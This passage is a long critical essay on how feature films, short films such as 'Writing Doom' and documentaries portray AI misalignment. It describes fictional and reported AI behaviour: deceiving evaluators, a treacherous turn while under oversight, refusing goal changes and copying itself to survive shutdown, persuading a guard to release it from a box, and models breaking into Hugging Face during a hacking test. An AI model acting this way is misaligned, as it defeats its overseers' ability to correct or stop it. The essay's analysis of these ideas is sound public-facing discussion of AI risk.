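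Boyd calls *Ex Machina* one of the most precise AI films of the century because the weak point in the security is one man's vanity. However, Alicia Vikander plays Ava as a captive woman with an odious jailer. Viewers can reasonably want her to escape, and they leave arguing about whether she really feels anything. A system that produces only text could deceive its evaluators just as well, whether or not it feels anything.

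The doll in *M3GAN* (2022) has the most ordinary instructions of the six. A roboticist at a toy company pairs it with her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. The goal is loosely worded, and the doll treats a neighbour's dog and a school bully as sources of harm to remove. The film also does a good job of showing why nobody catches the problem. In a demonstration, the doll comforts the girl so well that the company's executives want to launch it, though it is pursuing the same goal that makes it kill. In the last act, the doll declares that it is now its own primary user, and the film becomes a story about a villain in which the original goal no longer matters.

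### Why the machine gets a face and then loses

*M3GAN* changes direction when the thriller needs a final fight, and other films make similar changes to suit the drama. Films need something to show on screen, and Boyd explains that *The Terminator* works because it turns a catastrophe for the whole species into one unstoppable figure. The thriller *Mercy* (2026) had to do the same for an AI judge that gives a detective 90 minutes to prove his innocence, and its director, Timur Bekmambetov, cast Rebecca Ferguson in the role. In The National's *Mercy director* (2026), he describes her performance as "a person trying to understand the psychology of an algorithm". This fairly describes an actor's job but assumes that the algorithm has a psychology. His judge watches the detective, reconsiders its assumptions and learns to act differently, so it can be persuaded, like the computer in *WarGames*.

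Actors also need a motive to play, and audiences need one to follow the plot. "It wants to be free" takes one line, while "Clutter raised the score in training" takes a scene to explain, and some viewers will still ask what the machine wanted. Despite its title, the comedy *Misaligned*, in development at the London company that created the AI "actor" Tilly Norwood, also seems to rely on a machine with its own desires. In the synopsis given by Attack of the Fanboy's *AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood will star in feature film 'Misaligned'*, a rogue bot persuades Tilly to abandon her guardrails, and she begins to develop desires and ambitions of her own.

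Another convention is the duel. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* has no body, so the film gives it a human agent whom Tom Cruise can fight on the roof of a train. A fight makes a much better scene than an audit, but it suggests that the remedy for a dangerous AI system is courage during the crisis, when most of the useful work is done before anyone switches the system on.

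In films about dangerous AI, people usually win. Of the 157 films in Boyd's table, 81 show people averting the threat, 20 end in full catastrophe, and 56 have no such danger from AI. People therefore stop the threat in about four-fifths of the 101 films that have one. These figures are rough, because Boyd's article elsewhere refers to 61 films and its categories group a killer doll with a nuclear war. They still fit his description of AI films as "warnings built around wish fulfillment". Studios don't often release films in which people lose, but *Colossus* ends with the computer in charge and its maker swearing never to accept it.

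### The complaint about the Terminator

Many researchers are tired of the killer-robot image. In an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines about the rise of the robots, usually illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He counted three misconceptions in that picture: that the danger depends on consciousness, on evil, and on robots. A misaligned system could do a lot of damage with an internet connection. Campaigners against existential risk have another reason to dislike the image. According to the AGI blockbuster essay, the Terminator makes their warning look silly.

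*Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made a wider objection. The report, which came out of a project with Cave, Dihal and others, criticised exaggerated hopes and fears about AI and the heavy emphasis on machines that look human. It warned that these could misinform public debate and so affect research, funding and regulation. On this view, someone who is worrying about a humanoid robot has less attention left for a program that decides who gets a loan. Tegmark also objects to the focus on robots, but his concern is extinction rather than harms such as these. A reader can accept either objection without sharing the other's concern.

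The films were arguably useful, though, because in 1970 somebody with no technical training had hardly any other way to picture a computer that does what its makers asked and can't be stopped. HAL, Colossus and Skynet all come into conflict with people who try to interrupt them, which is the problem of the red button in the ball-bearing factory. Boyd argues that the AI safety debate was taking place in cinema long before "alignment" was a common word, and that by the 2010s a blockbuster no longer had to explain why a self-aware system might threaten civilisation. Later campaigners had an audience that already knew the outline, and it is probably easier to say "like Skynet, but without the hatred" than to begin with reinforcement learning.

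Whether these films help people understand real AI failures depends on which one they remember. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, someone who remembered *Colossus* would have asked what the models had been told to do. This was the right question, because the models were trying to succeed at a hacking test. Someone who remembered Skynet would have asked when the models became conscious and why they were angry. Neither consciousness nor anger is needed to explain the break-in, but a person expecting a war with machines could easily find that reassuring. *Colossus* and *WarGames* are therefore good preparation for real failures, but *The Terminator*, the most famous of these films, is rather poor preparation. These judgements are based on the films' plots, and it would take surveys and experiments to find out how much viewers absorb from them.

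### Artificial: the company as the villain

*Artificial*, the most prominent new feature about AI risk, tells the story of OpenAI rather than of a robot. Luca Guadagnino directed it from a script by Simon Rich, with Andrew Garfield as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Yura Borisov as its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to Tech Times UK's *Sam Altman's AI Doomsday Fears Come to Life in 'Artificial'* (2026), the film centres on the five days in November 2023 when the board removed Altman and then took him back. The story begins in 2003, when Sutskever meets the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, played by Mark Rylance.

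The film nearly failed to reach cinemas. Amazon confirmed in June 2026 that it had dropped the film, according to Film News' *Monica Barbaro 'trusted' Artificial would find new home after being dropped* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield’s Sam Altman Movie After Amazon*, reported that month that other distributors had also turned it down. Neon, an American independent distributor, then bought it. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, says that Amazon MGM shelved the $40 million production because of Amazon's extensive business ties with OpenAI. Amazon gave no reason, though the two companies' $50 billion deal makes the suspicion understandable. Bleeding Cool's *Artificial* (2026) mentions another theory, that the film was bad, and adds that the real story may never come out.

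*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on October 5, 2026, and had a gala screening in London six days later. The first reactions collected in Outlook India's *Artificial Buzz* include "bone-chilling" and "best film in a decade", though early reactions from festival audiences tend to be generous. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* admires the film but finds it didactic in places. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) gives it a B and describes Garfield's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) is the least favorable, complaining that the script reduces Sutskever to a function of the plot and shows very little genuine human contact. Yorke's *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (2026) classes it as horror. Neon plans to open it in select cinemas on Christmas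 Day and more widely later.

Critics disagree about the quality of *Artificial* but mostly agree that its subject is how a company behaved. According to ScreenAnarchy, the film's whole point is that the dangers of AI come from the moral failures of its creators. One critic quoted by Outlook India wrote that the truly artificial thing was in the boardroom and never in the machines. By these accounts, the film shows the people who decide to build a system and rush it to the public, whom older films mostly leave out. It would expand the first minute of the factory story to feature length, adding the engineer's employers but leaving out the pallets. A viewer could form a strong opinion of Sam Altman without learning why a control system would block a door.

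Bogen's description comes closest to linking the two. Bogen writes that AI appears in the film as an extension of ambition and of the relentless pursuit of objectives, without hesitation or compassion. That resembles what researchers say about systems that optimise a badly chosen goal. But it attributes the problem to the owners' character, and a kind and patient owner who wrote "maximise output" would get the same pallets. TheWrap's reviewer notes that the script takes care to show people's initial good intentions, so the film may put less of the blame on bad character than its villain suggests. When Hinton first meets the young Sutskever, he asks whether he has considered the link between knowledge and patience. This is good advice, but Sutskever would need more than patience to know how to specify a goal.

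### Two thrillers still to come

In *Alignment*, a system fails and a company behaves badly. It is the first script by Natan Dotan, who has worked in data science and holds a doctorate in sociology. TheWrap's *Fifth Season, Makeready Acquire AI Spec Script 'Alignment' in 7-Figure Deal* reports that the production companies Fifth Season and Makeready bought it after a bidding war for $1.25 million, rising to $3 million if the film goes ahead. Film Stories' *Alignment* gives the figure as $3.25 million and dates the sale to December 2024. Either sum is unusually large for an original story by an unknown writer, which suggests that producers saw commercial potential in the subject without any help from campaigners.

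In *Alignment*, a technology company's latest AI model begins to manipulate global markets and stir up international conflict. A principled board member and a software engineer who is out of his depth must persuade their profit-obsessed colleagues to shut it down before a catastrophe. TheWrap's report compares the project to *Margin Call* and *Contagion*, which are both encouraging precedents. *Contagion* is a thriller about a virus, which has no motive, and *Margin Call* is one about people in an office reading numbers. The conflict in *Alignment* is also between colleagues, so the film wouldn't need to turn the AI into a character.

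The published outline of *Alignment* omits the most important detail, why the model manipulates markets. If somebody told it to make money and it found that wars move prices, the film could show specification gaming on a large scale. If the model simply turns bad, the film will have greedy executives in place of an explanation. ThePrint's *‘Pride and Prejudice’ director Joe Wright to direct AI thriller ‘Alignment’* (February 2025) reported that Wright had won the job after strong competition among directors. In autumn 2026, he was still due to make the film.

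Joseph Gordon-Levitt's thriller for Netflix is further along, but its plot is secret. He is directing it from a script he wrote with Kieran Fitzgerald, who also worked on *Snowden*. Rachel McAdams replaced Anne Hathaway, and *MCU Star, Toni Collette, & 2 More Cast* (Tomar, 2026) reported in June that Toni Collette and others had joined the cast. The Cinemaholic's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt’s '2034' Starts Filming in Atlanta in April* called the film "2034", but other reports, including Geo News' *Joseph Gordon-Levitt set to mark comeback with new project after hiatus*, called it untitled, so "2034" may be a working title.

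Gordon-Levitt's public statements leave open what kind of film it will be. In 2025 he signed a petition to halt the development of superintelligence until there are clear safety standards, according to Afisha Daily's *Тони Коллетт снимется в триллере Джозефа Гордона-Левита об искусственном интеллекте*, and asked in a video why anyone would build an AI smarter than a human. That concern could lead to a film about a system nobody can control. But at a United Nations forum the same year, he argued that people should own the data they produce and share in the money made from it, which is a complaint about companies. The script could address either concern, and with such a large cast it may well attempt both.

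## How do short fiction films explain misalignment?

Most short fiction films about AI risk are made to convey a message. Producers competed for the script of the thriller *Alignment*, but hardly anybody pays to see a short film, so campaign groups or the filmmakers themselves cover the cost and release it free online. They therefore face no commercial pressure to add action scenes. The most famous example, *Slaughterbots* (2017), set a pattern for later films, although it isn't about misalignment. An organisation with a message pays, experts vouch for the content, and the audience watches a drama instead of reading a report.

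### A weapon with a sales pitch

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The film opens with a technology executive presenting a new product, a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. He says nuclear weapons are obsolete because a $25 million order of these drones can kill half a city. Unknown people then get hold of the drones and use them to murder members of Congress and student activists.

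The launch lets the film explain the technology without stopping the story, which many films about AI fail to do. A salesman would naturally explain what his product does, how precisely it works and what it costs. The film then shows each selling point in a killing. For example, the drones that fly into the Senate are precise enough to kill senators on only one side of the aisle. At the end, Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds and says that the film merely combines and miniaturises technologies that already exist.

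Russell told Gizmodo that ministers and military lawyers were "stuck in the 1950s", arguing about whether a machine can ever be truly autonomous while the technology moved ahead. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that he presented *Slaughterbots* in Geneva during the UN's talks on conventional weapons, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. At the same talks, Digital Trends reported, India's disarmament ambassador said that the robots were not taking over the world and that "Humans are still in charge". Humans are also in charge throughout *Slaughterbots*. The drones kill the people their owners want dead, so the film shows misuse rather than misalignment. It gives viewers good reason to worry about who buys an AI system, but doesn't prompt them to consider what goals the system itself might have.

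### Could it really happen?

Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons specialist at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied within weeks in an op-ed, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He called the film excellent propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found doubtful or fanciful: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can coordinate large-scale attacks. He thought chicken wire would stop the film's drones. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered that such weapons could plausibly develop into weapons of mass destruction, and that Scharre's pessimism about bans did not fit the historical record.

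In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017), a computer security researcher who also runs a small drone company, accepted the scenario but rejected the remedy. He estimated that with a budget of $10 million he could produce such drones for roughly $200 each. At that price, the executive's $25 million would buy 125,000 of them, so the sales pitch isn't absurd. Weaver feared that these weapons were inevitable and wanted governments to pay for cheap defences that police could safely use in a city. His estimate shows that somebody could build the drones, but most of Scharre's doubts were about what governments and terrorists would do with them. The film can't settle those doubts, because an effects company added its swarm in post-production.

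In 2021 the Future of Life Institute released a sequel that included a remedy, the Red Cross's proposal for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Institute said the first film had been viewed more than 70 million times and told its critics that slaughterbots had since appeared on the battlefield. But by then the Institute was using the word for any weapon that picks out and kills people without human intervention, and the use of one such weapon in a war doesn't prove that a swarm could kill half a city.

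The countries in the Geneva talks have not yet agreed on a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, which may or may not be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the talks work by consensus, a single country can block an agreement. The outcome is therefore a poor test of the film, which could have persuaded nearly every delegation without producing a treaty.

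The film frightened Suzy Shepherd, a British video editor who went on to make *Writing Doom*. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), she says that if she read that autonomous weapons were a much smaller problem than engineered pandemics, she would still feel more afraid of the weapons. Her fear came from the film and didn't depend on her judgement of the risk.

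### Seventy thousand dollars for an explanation

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute turned to misalignment with *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest for material in any medium that would help a chosen audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The question presupposes a threat. In its brief, the Institute also wrote that if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to lose control by default. But it gave entrants a reading list of arguments against this view, because their audience might be sceptical.

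Nine judges scored the entries on three criteria. The Institute ranked effectiveness at conveying the risks first, and warned that an entry that conveyed them poorly was very unlikely to succeed. Entries also had to be scientifically accurate and plausible. The remaining criterion was accessibility and portability, meaning that many people could enjoy the work in many settings. The Institute described wide distribution as a bonus.

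The contest's stated reason for wanting accuracy is that an unrealistic portrayal is unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously. This may well be wrong, since *The Day After Tomorrow* left filmgoers more willing to spend money on reducing greenhouse gases and more confused about the science. There are better reasons to be accurate, and organizers who value accuracy mainly because it persuades will have trouble explaining why a persuasive but inaccurate film should lose. The panel was also stronger on communication than on technical matters. Most of the judges worked in communications, ethics, compliance or governance, and the published biographies describe none of them as an alignment researcher.

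More than 180 entries arrived. The Institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but it liked *Writing Doom* so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000, which brought the total to $70,000.

The judges repeatedly commented on length. One struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated introduction to existential risk. Two thought a 34-minute video was too long and suggested 7 to 12 minutes or 10 to 15. A judge praised another video for lasting only nine minutes, but still found it hard to imagine anyone watching all of it. Even for an interview with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most famous researchers in the field, a judge thought a series of short videos would probably work better.

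The judges were more relaxed about accuracy. One excused the sensationalism of a graphic novel because readers expect it of a comic. Another called an animation about a superintelligent AI named Messi exaggerated, but considered it a fair reflection of common discussions in AI safety. Judges also praised some entries for the number of risks they covered, which is separate from accuracy and can easily make an explanation less clear.

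The Great Plan, one of the $10,000 winners, is a short drama about an AI system's plan that nobody can evaluate. A president announces the plan to an ecstatic audience, while the people who have to carry it out wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask. The film illustrates passive loss of control well. One judge liked that the plan stays a mystery. But viewers who never learn the system's goal can't tell whether it is misaligned or the president is hiding something.

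### Every plot fails

*Writing Doom* takes place in the writers' room of a television drama about the British intelligence services. The network's executives want an artificial superintelligence as the villain of the next season, and Jerry, the head writer, thinks the idea is silly. Max, a newcomer who writes fan fiction and is doing a doctorate in machine learning, has to explain to the others what such a villain would be like. Jerry says it would be too easy to defeat, Max says it would be impossible, and they spend the rest of the film arguing about this.

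The writers first reject the villains they already know how to write, such as chatbots that take people's jobs, criminals with AI tools, and autonomous weapons, because none of these is a superintelligence. The dialogue then takes only a few lines to separate misalignment from misuse. Max says that with a real superintelligence, the bad guy is the intelligence itself and not the person using it.

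Then somebody objects that a machine can't want anything. The reply is that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win, much as genes behave as if they want to survive, and neither has to be conscious. Max says the machine's goal could be bad because it is very hard to specify exactly what people want. When a colleague proposes the goal of increasing happiness and defines happiness as dopamine, Max imagines a trillion caged rats on a constant supply of heroin.

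Gail, the technology consultant, says that such a clever machine would know what its makers had meant, but that people know their genes "meant" them to have babies and invented condoms anyway. She is distinguishing between knowing what somebody wanted and wanting it too. Her answer may be the most useful in the film, because viewers often assume that misalignment is a misunderstanding that a sufficiently intelligent machine would clear up.

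The writers then consider telling the system to follow human values, watching it for suspicious behaviour and turning it off if necessary. Max replies that training amounts to giving a system a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and that a system could earn approval by pretending until it was too powerful to stop. They also consider locking it in an underground computer with no internet, but it could persuade someone to release it, just as Einstein would eventually have persuaded one of his captors if Neanderthals had imprisoned him. Gail doubts that anybody would lock it up, because a company that wants a useful AI has to let it do things.

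Finally, Jerry starts a game to help the team invent plots. One side plays the humans and the other plays the AI, and he puts people on the side they wouldn't naturally take to make them think. The humans ask the AI to let them change its goals. It refuses, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because by his present values the result would be terrible. The humans then try force, but the AI has copied itself onto a million hard drives. They propose turning off every power grid on Earth, but can't say how they would persuade everyone to do it at once against an enemy nobody can see.

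### Chess instead of paperclips

The chess example adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. In Max's version, the goal is to maximize the probability of winning at chess. A sufficiently capable system would take over the world's computers and electricity to learn more chess. Hospitals would lose power, food supplies would fail, and millions of people would starve, although nobody had told the system to harm them and it had no hostility toward them.

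Chess is a better example than paperclips in a few ways. Unlike a superintelligent paperclip machine, Stockfish, the chess program Max mentions, already exists, and no human can beat it. Winning at chess also sounds like a goal with a natural end, so the audience can share Jerry's doubt about how much chess there is to learn. The film also uses Stockfish again later, when Jerry demands to know exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Max says he doesn't know, just as he can't predict Stockfish's moves when he plays it but knows he will lose. Shepherd says she took this argument from a talk, possibly one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about superintelligence.

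When asked how much chess there is to learn, Max wrongly says that there are more board positions than atoms in the universe. Estimates put the number of legal positions at around 10 to the power 45, and the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10 to the power 80. His claim is true of possible games, which are sequences of positions. His argument still holds, since working through either the positions or the games would keep a computer busy for ever.

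The bigger distortion is where the goal comes from. A person states it in words, as at the ball-bearing factory, and one of the writers compares the AI to a genie, so viewers may think a better-worded wish would have been safe. Max's remark about thumbs up and thumbs down is closer to how people train today's models, but he also says that a chatbot actually wants to predict the next word. The CoinRun agent gives reason to doubt that, because it ran past the coin that earned its reward.

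Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that the script contains both accounts because her first draft drew on ideas in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while a later adviser had a background in language models. She calls the result "a little bit of smooshing" of two frameworks.

### The point that was nearly missing

That adviser came late. Shepherd rushed the first draft and gave it to a friend who does AI safety research. He reviewed it in detail and approved it, and she made what she calls the terrible mistake of concluding that it was accurate and that everyone in the field agreed. About a week before filming, she showed it to someone else, who thought it was great but said she had missed the main point, and that without that point the rest was interesting but didn't worry him.

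The missing point was the treacherous turn, the idea that a misaligned system would behave well while people could still correct it. Shepherd added a speech to explain it. Max asks Jerry to imagine he is five years old and has inherited a multi-billion-dollar company. He has to hire an adult to run it, but all the candidates are cleverer than he is and know he is watching, so the dishonest ones will behave perfectly. He may even prefer them, since an honest adult would forbid ice cream for dinner and a crook would tell him it was good for his teeth.

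The second adviser finds a real gap in the argument. Stockfish beats people from an equal starting position, but a superintelligence would start at a disadvantage because people already own the power stations, the money and the armies. A grandmaster who begins a queen ahead has good chances even against Stockfish. If the AI announced its plans on the first day, the humans in Jerry's game might do quite well. It becomes much more dangerous if it can appear helpful for years while people gradually hand those resources over.

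The five-year-old also shows why testing might not help. A judge who can't assess the work will reward whatever looks good, as human evaluators did when their approval taught AI systems to be more convincing without being more correct. The comparison misleads in one respect, though, because the crook was dishonest before the interview, while a model gets whatever aims it has from training. A closer analogy would have the child raising the adults and accidentally teaching some of them to lie. Unlike the child, researchers can also run the same test on thousands of copies or look for clues inside the system, although these methods are far from reliable.

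Shepherd admits that the speech feels shoehorned into the script and is one of the longer monologues. Elsewhere she tried to have Max introduce an idea and let the others extend and argue about it, so that he wouldn't be lecturing them. Viewers don't seem to mind the speech. One of the YouTube comments collected by the programmer Pluimers (2025) in *Writing Doom* calls the five-year-old "a fantastic analogy".

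The second adviser also questioned the wording of several lines that the first had liked, including one that Shepherd had copied from the contest's web page. She kept that line and suggested, in effect, that he raise it with the Institute. It may have been Max's statement that we "lose control by default", which closely matches the brief. Some of the adviser's other corrections made the dialogue sound like a philosophy paper. He objected to the line that ChatGPT wants to be helpful. Shepherd kept it because a person in that room would talk like that, and because the expert isn't the one who says it. This seems a reasonable rule for dialogue if someone else in the scene knows better, but here the expert says something similar a few minutes later.

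### Five people in a room

Shepherd set *Writing Doom* in a single room because she had little time and was partly relying on her own money. To prepare, she rewatched *12 Angry Men*, along with *Mass*, another film about people talking round a table. The setting also means that the AI never appears. It has no face and no actor who needs a motive, so the audience can't mistake it for a person, as they can with Ava or HAL. But they also never see a system do anything. They hear a clever young man describe such a failure and have to decide whether to trust him, whereas in the factory story they can watch the pallets pile up against the door and work out the reason themselves.

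The humour stops this from becoming a lecture. When Max says that chatbots now reason at undergraduate level, somebody asks whether he has ever met an undergraduate. Shepherd wanted people to enjoy the film even if it left them no more interested in AI, and she was thinking of viewers such as her mother, who would never look for information about it. The writers differ in age and interests for the same reason. One of them loves music and wouldn't give it up, although human hearing did not evolve for it, and this is how he understands that a system could value something its makers never intended.

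The film explains misalignment mostly through answers to its sceptics' questions. Shepherd had read *Superintelligence* years earlier and thought she understood the subject, but when she had a character suggest just turning the AI off, she realised she didn't know the answer. After that, whenever an argument seemed contrived to her, she had someone at the table say so, then read until she could write the reply. The film's objections are therefore real, at least for an intelligent outsider.

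None of the sceptics is an expert, however. When the interviewer asked Shepherd whether she had considered a second machine learning researcher who disagreed with Max, she said that there was only so much room and that she didn't want to add counter-arguments she found weak just for balance. Viewers could easily assume that Max speaks for his whole profession, but Shepherd's impression was that perhaps a majority of people in machine learning did not share his fear. Max does concede that the arguments are fuzzy and that what he fears may not happen. Both concessions came from advice Shepherd received on the script. She is less pessimistic than he is.

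Gail's change of mind has a similar effect. By the time Jerry reminds her that she writes articles about how new technologies scare idiots, she is taking Max seriously. Shepherd wanted to recreate her own experience of being more frightened by watching composed, intelligent people fail to find a way out than by anything in a big action film. This works well as drama but is weak evidence, because the scriptwriter decides whether they find one. Jerry's team complains that Max and his allies keep playing the "smartass card", meaning that any plan must fail because the AI is cleverer than the planner. The complaint is fair, and the writers never really answer it. If the system is as far above people as people are above ants, any plan will fail. The argument tells viewers much less about a system that is only somewhat better than its makers, or better at some things and worse at others.

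Shepherd seems to have worried more than her sponsors did about using fiction to persuade. She told the Future of Life Institute that any fiction with a message feels a little like propaganda to her, because she knows she could have made an equally good film about how AI risk doesn't matter. The interviewer reassured her that good arguments supported her film.

### A child and a box

In Suzy Shepherd's *Seat at the Table* (2026), a girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its most advanced system, Liam, which she pictures as a polite and very clever child. The company's co-founder says that the new version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to doubt whether her father can control what he has made. Shepherd announced the film on the Effective Altruism Forum as a quick introduction for people who know fairly little about AI.

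A child is a good image for a system whose makers shape it without designing it in detail, because parents also reward and correct their children and are sometimes astonished by the result. The image also helps viewers understand why the company is a poor judge of whether its system is dangerous, as a proud father would be of his son. But children share their parents' biology, and most of them grow up to care about other people without anybody having to work out how to make that happen. A viewer may expect the same of Liam. Pressing the red button at the factory stops some machines, but picturing the system as a child makes switching it off seem like harming a little boy. Eva only imagines Liam as a boy, which hints to attentive viewers that the likeness is in her head.

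*Writing Doom* reverses the comparison, with humanity as the five-year-old and the AI as the adult applying for the job. Together, the two films show AI as a child who needs guidance and as an adult who can't be supervised. Developers face some of each problem, but neither film prepares viewers for the problem shown in the other.

*Escape Experiment*, a French short shot in 2023 on a crowdfunded budget of about $3,000, uses a much older plot device. An increasingly capable AI tries to escape onto the internet during the night. Its programmer wants to keep it confined, and a janitor happens to be in the way. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-playing exercise in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, using only typed messages, to let it out.

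The box gives a filmmaker a setting, a deadline and a possible exit, which the subject usually lacks. It also shows clearly that a computer is only as secure as the people who look after it. The janitor is a sensible addition because experts aren't the only people with access. However, the AI has to want freedom from the first scene, as in many of the cinema features, and an audience could easily take that wish as the explanation for its misalignment. An accurate version would have to explain what the AI could achieve outside the box that it couldn't achieve inside.

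The boxed-AI setting has also dated, as the film's director conceded. In *Writing Doom*, Gail objects that companies connect their models to the internet because customers want them there. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did start out confined, but by controls on a computer network, and getting past those makes a duller scene than a conversation with a janitor at night. The director also expected some viewers to find the plot far-fetched and others to feel that it didn't go far enough. Anyone who writes a character much cleverer than themselves has this problem. Shepherd avoided it by having Max admit that he had no idea what the AI would do.

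### Away from doom

At the end of *Writing Doom*, Jerry telephones the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and do a normal AI story. Max then suggests setting the season in the present, with heroes who try to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until people know what they are doing. This idea cheers the writers up at once because it finally gives their characters something to do.

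Shepherd has since moved in the same direction. She wrote on the forum that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". Her early drafts of *Seat at the Table* dwelt on the risks, and she struggled with them until she remembered that the subject had first attracted her because it was interesting as well as important. She thinks this sense of wonder made the film much better. Attractive visions of the future, the usual alternative to doom, have almost no effect on her. For her next project she wants to try "making prevention sexy".

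This is a filmmaker's judgement about what motivates people, and experiments that compare fear with hope can test it better than she can. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal. She asked forum readers to show *Seat at the Table* to people who didn't understand AI and report how they reacted, because she finds it hard to tell what effect a film has, especially on newcomers. She said similar reports about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful. Such reports can show a writer where people laughed or got lost. But readers of that forum are likely to care about AI risk already, and they choose which friends to invite. Those friends will probably be polite about a film when they watch it with the person who recommended it.

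The comments that Pluimers gathered have the opposite weakness, since they come from people who found the film themselves and liked it enough to write. Two say they work in or study machine learning, and another recommends Bostrom's book. Some viewers understood the mechanism. One wrote that a superintelligence would pursue its goals by means nobody could predict, and that people might end up in small reserves, like mountain gorillas, without any ill will on its part. Another took the comparison with music to mean that AI might farm humans for its pleasure, which brings back the cruel machine that Shepherd had worked hard to avoid.

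She also said in the interview that people don't really watch short films, and that she has seen interesting ones get 12 views on YouTube. The contest persuaded her to make *Writing Doom* because it meant that at least somebody wanted it. She would like to turn it into a feature if she can find funding.

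## What do documentaries do with the subject?

Documentaries on the subject consist largely of people talking about AI. A documentary can't invent an AI system and give it a goal, as a short fiction film can, and a real misaligned system offers very little to look at. Three of these documentaries premiered at American festivals in the first half of 2026, and two more, both by people close to the AI safety community, were in post-production that summer. The most prominent of the five is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features released in American cinemas on March 27, 2026.

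### Eighty emails and a baby

*The AI Doc* grew out of the 2023 Oscars, where *Navalny* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* both won. The teams behind the two films thought they might make a documentary about AI together in a year, but it took almost three. Three weeks after the ceremony, the producer Ted Tremper sent more than 80 emails to leaders of the AI industry and got six replies, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP. Those six people talked off the record, came to trust the team and eventually helped it reach the chief executives. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, mentions roughly 140 preliminary interviews. More than 40 people then spoke on camera, and their transcripts run to about 3,300 pages.

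Daniel Roher, the director of *Navalny*, turned the job down at first, and after accepting it he thought he had made a grave mistake. He co-directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. Both men were expecting children while they worked on it, and Roher appears on screen as an anxious father-to-be who asks the experts whether this is a good time to have a child. He told the Associated Press that he was a stand-in for everyone, a "pea-brain regular person". The makers assumed that viewers would know nothing about AI. Tremper, a producer, reports that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood the film, but his father is not an impartial viewer.

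A worried parent gives viewers somebody to identify with, which should make the film more persuasive if Moyer-Gusé is right. But experts can answer Roher's question with a forecast, or just by sounding hopeful or worried, without explaining how AI works. One interviewee tells him that now is the best time in human history to have a child. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against technology's harms, says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Viewers learn how far apart the experts are, but not what they disagree about. Asking why an AI system would do something its makers didn't want is just as simple, and much harder to answer without explaining how AI works.

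### Fear, then hope, then the chief executives

Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review* describes a film in three parts, featuring first people who expect disaster, then people who expect AI to solve the world's problems, and finally the heads of AI companies. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026) adds that a primer comes before the warnings. In it, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and other researchers explain that AI models learn from more data than anyone could read in several lifetimes. Some of them admit that the makers of these systems can't fully explain how parts of them work.

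The pessimists include Eliezer Yudkowsky. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, is among the optimists and promises today's children "a period of glorious transformation". The journalist Karen Hao and the linguist Emily Bender discuss the electricity and water data centres use and the people AI already affects. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appear last.

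This order works well as drama. By the time Altman appears, viewers have heard the best and worst predictions and want someone in charge to settle the matter. Roher asks whether Altman can assure him that everything will be fine, and Altman replies, "That is impossible." His reply might have sounded modest if the film had opened with the executives.

The company heads also discuss the race to build AGI. Amodei says on camera, "This train isn't going to stop." In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview, Harris compares AI development to an arms race and says this will change once people fear losing together more than they fear losing to a rival. The race explains well why people keep building a technology that frightens them, but it doesn't explain why the technology would go wrong, since a company with no competitors could still train an agent that learns the wrong goal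 and runs past the coin.

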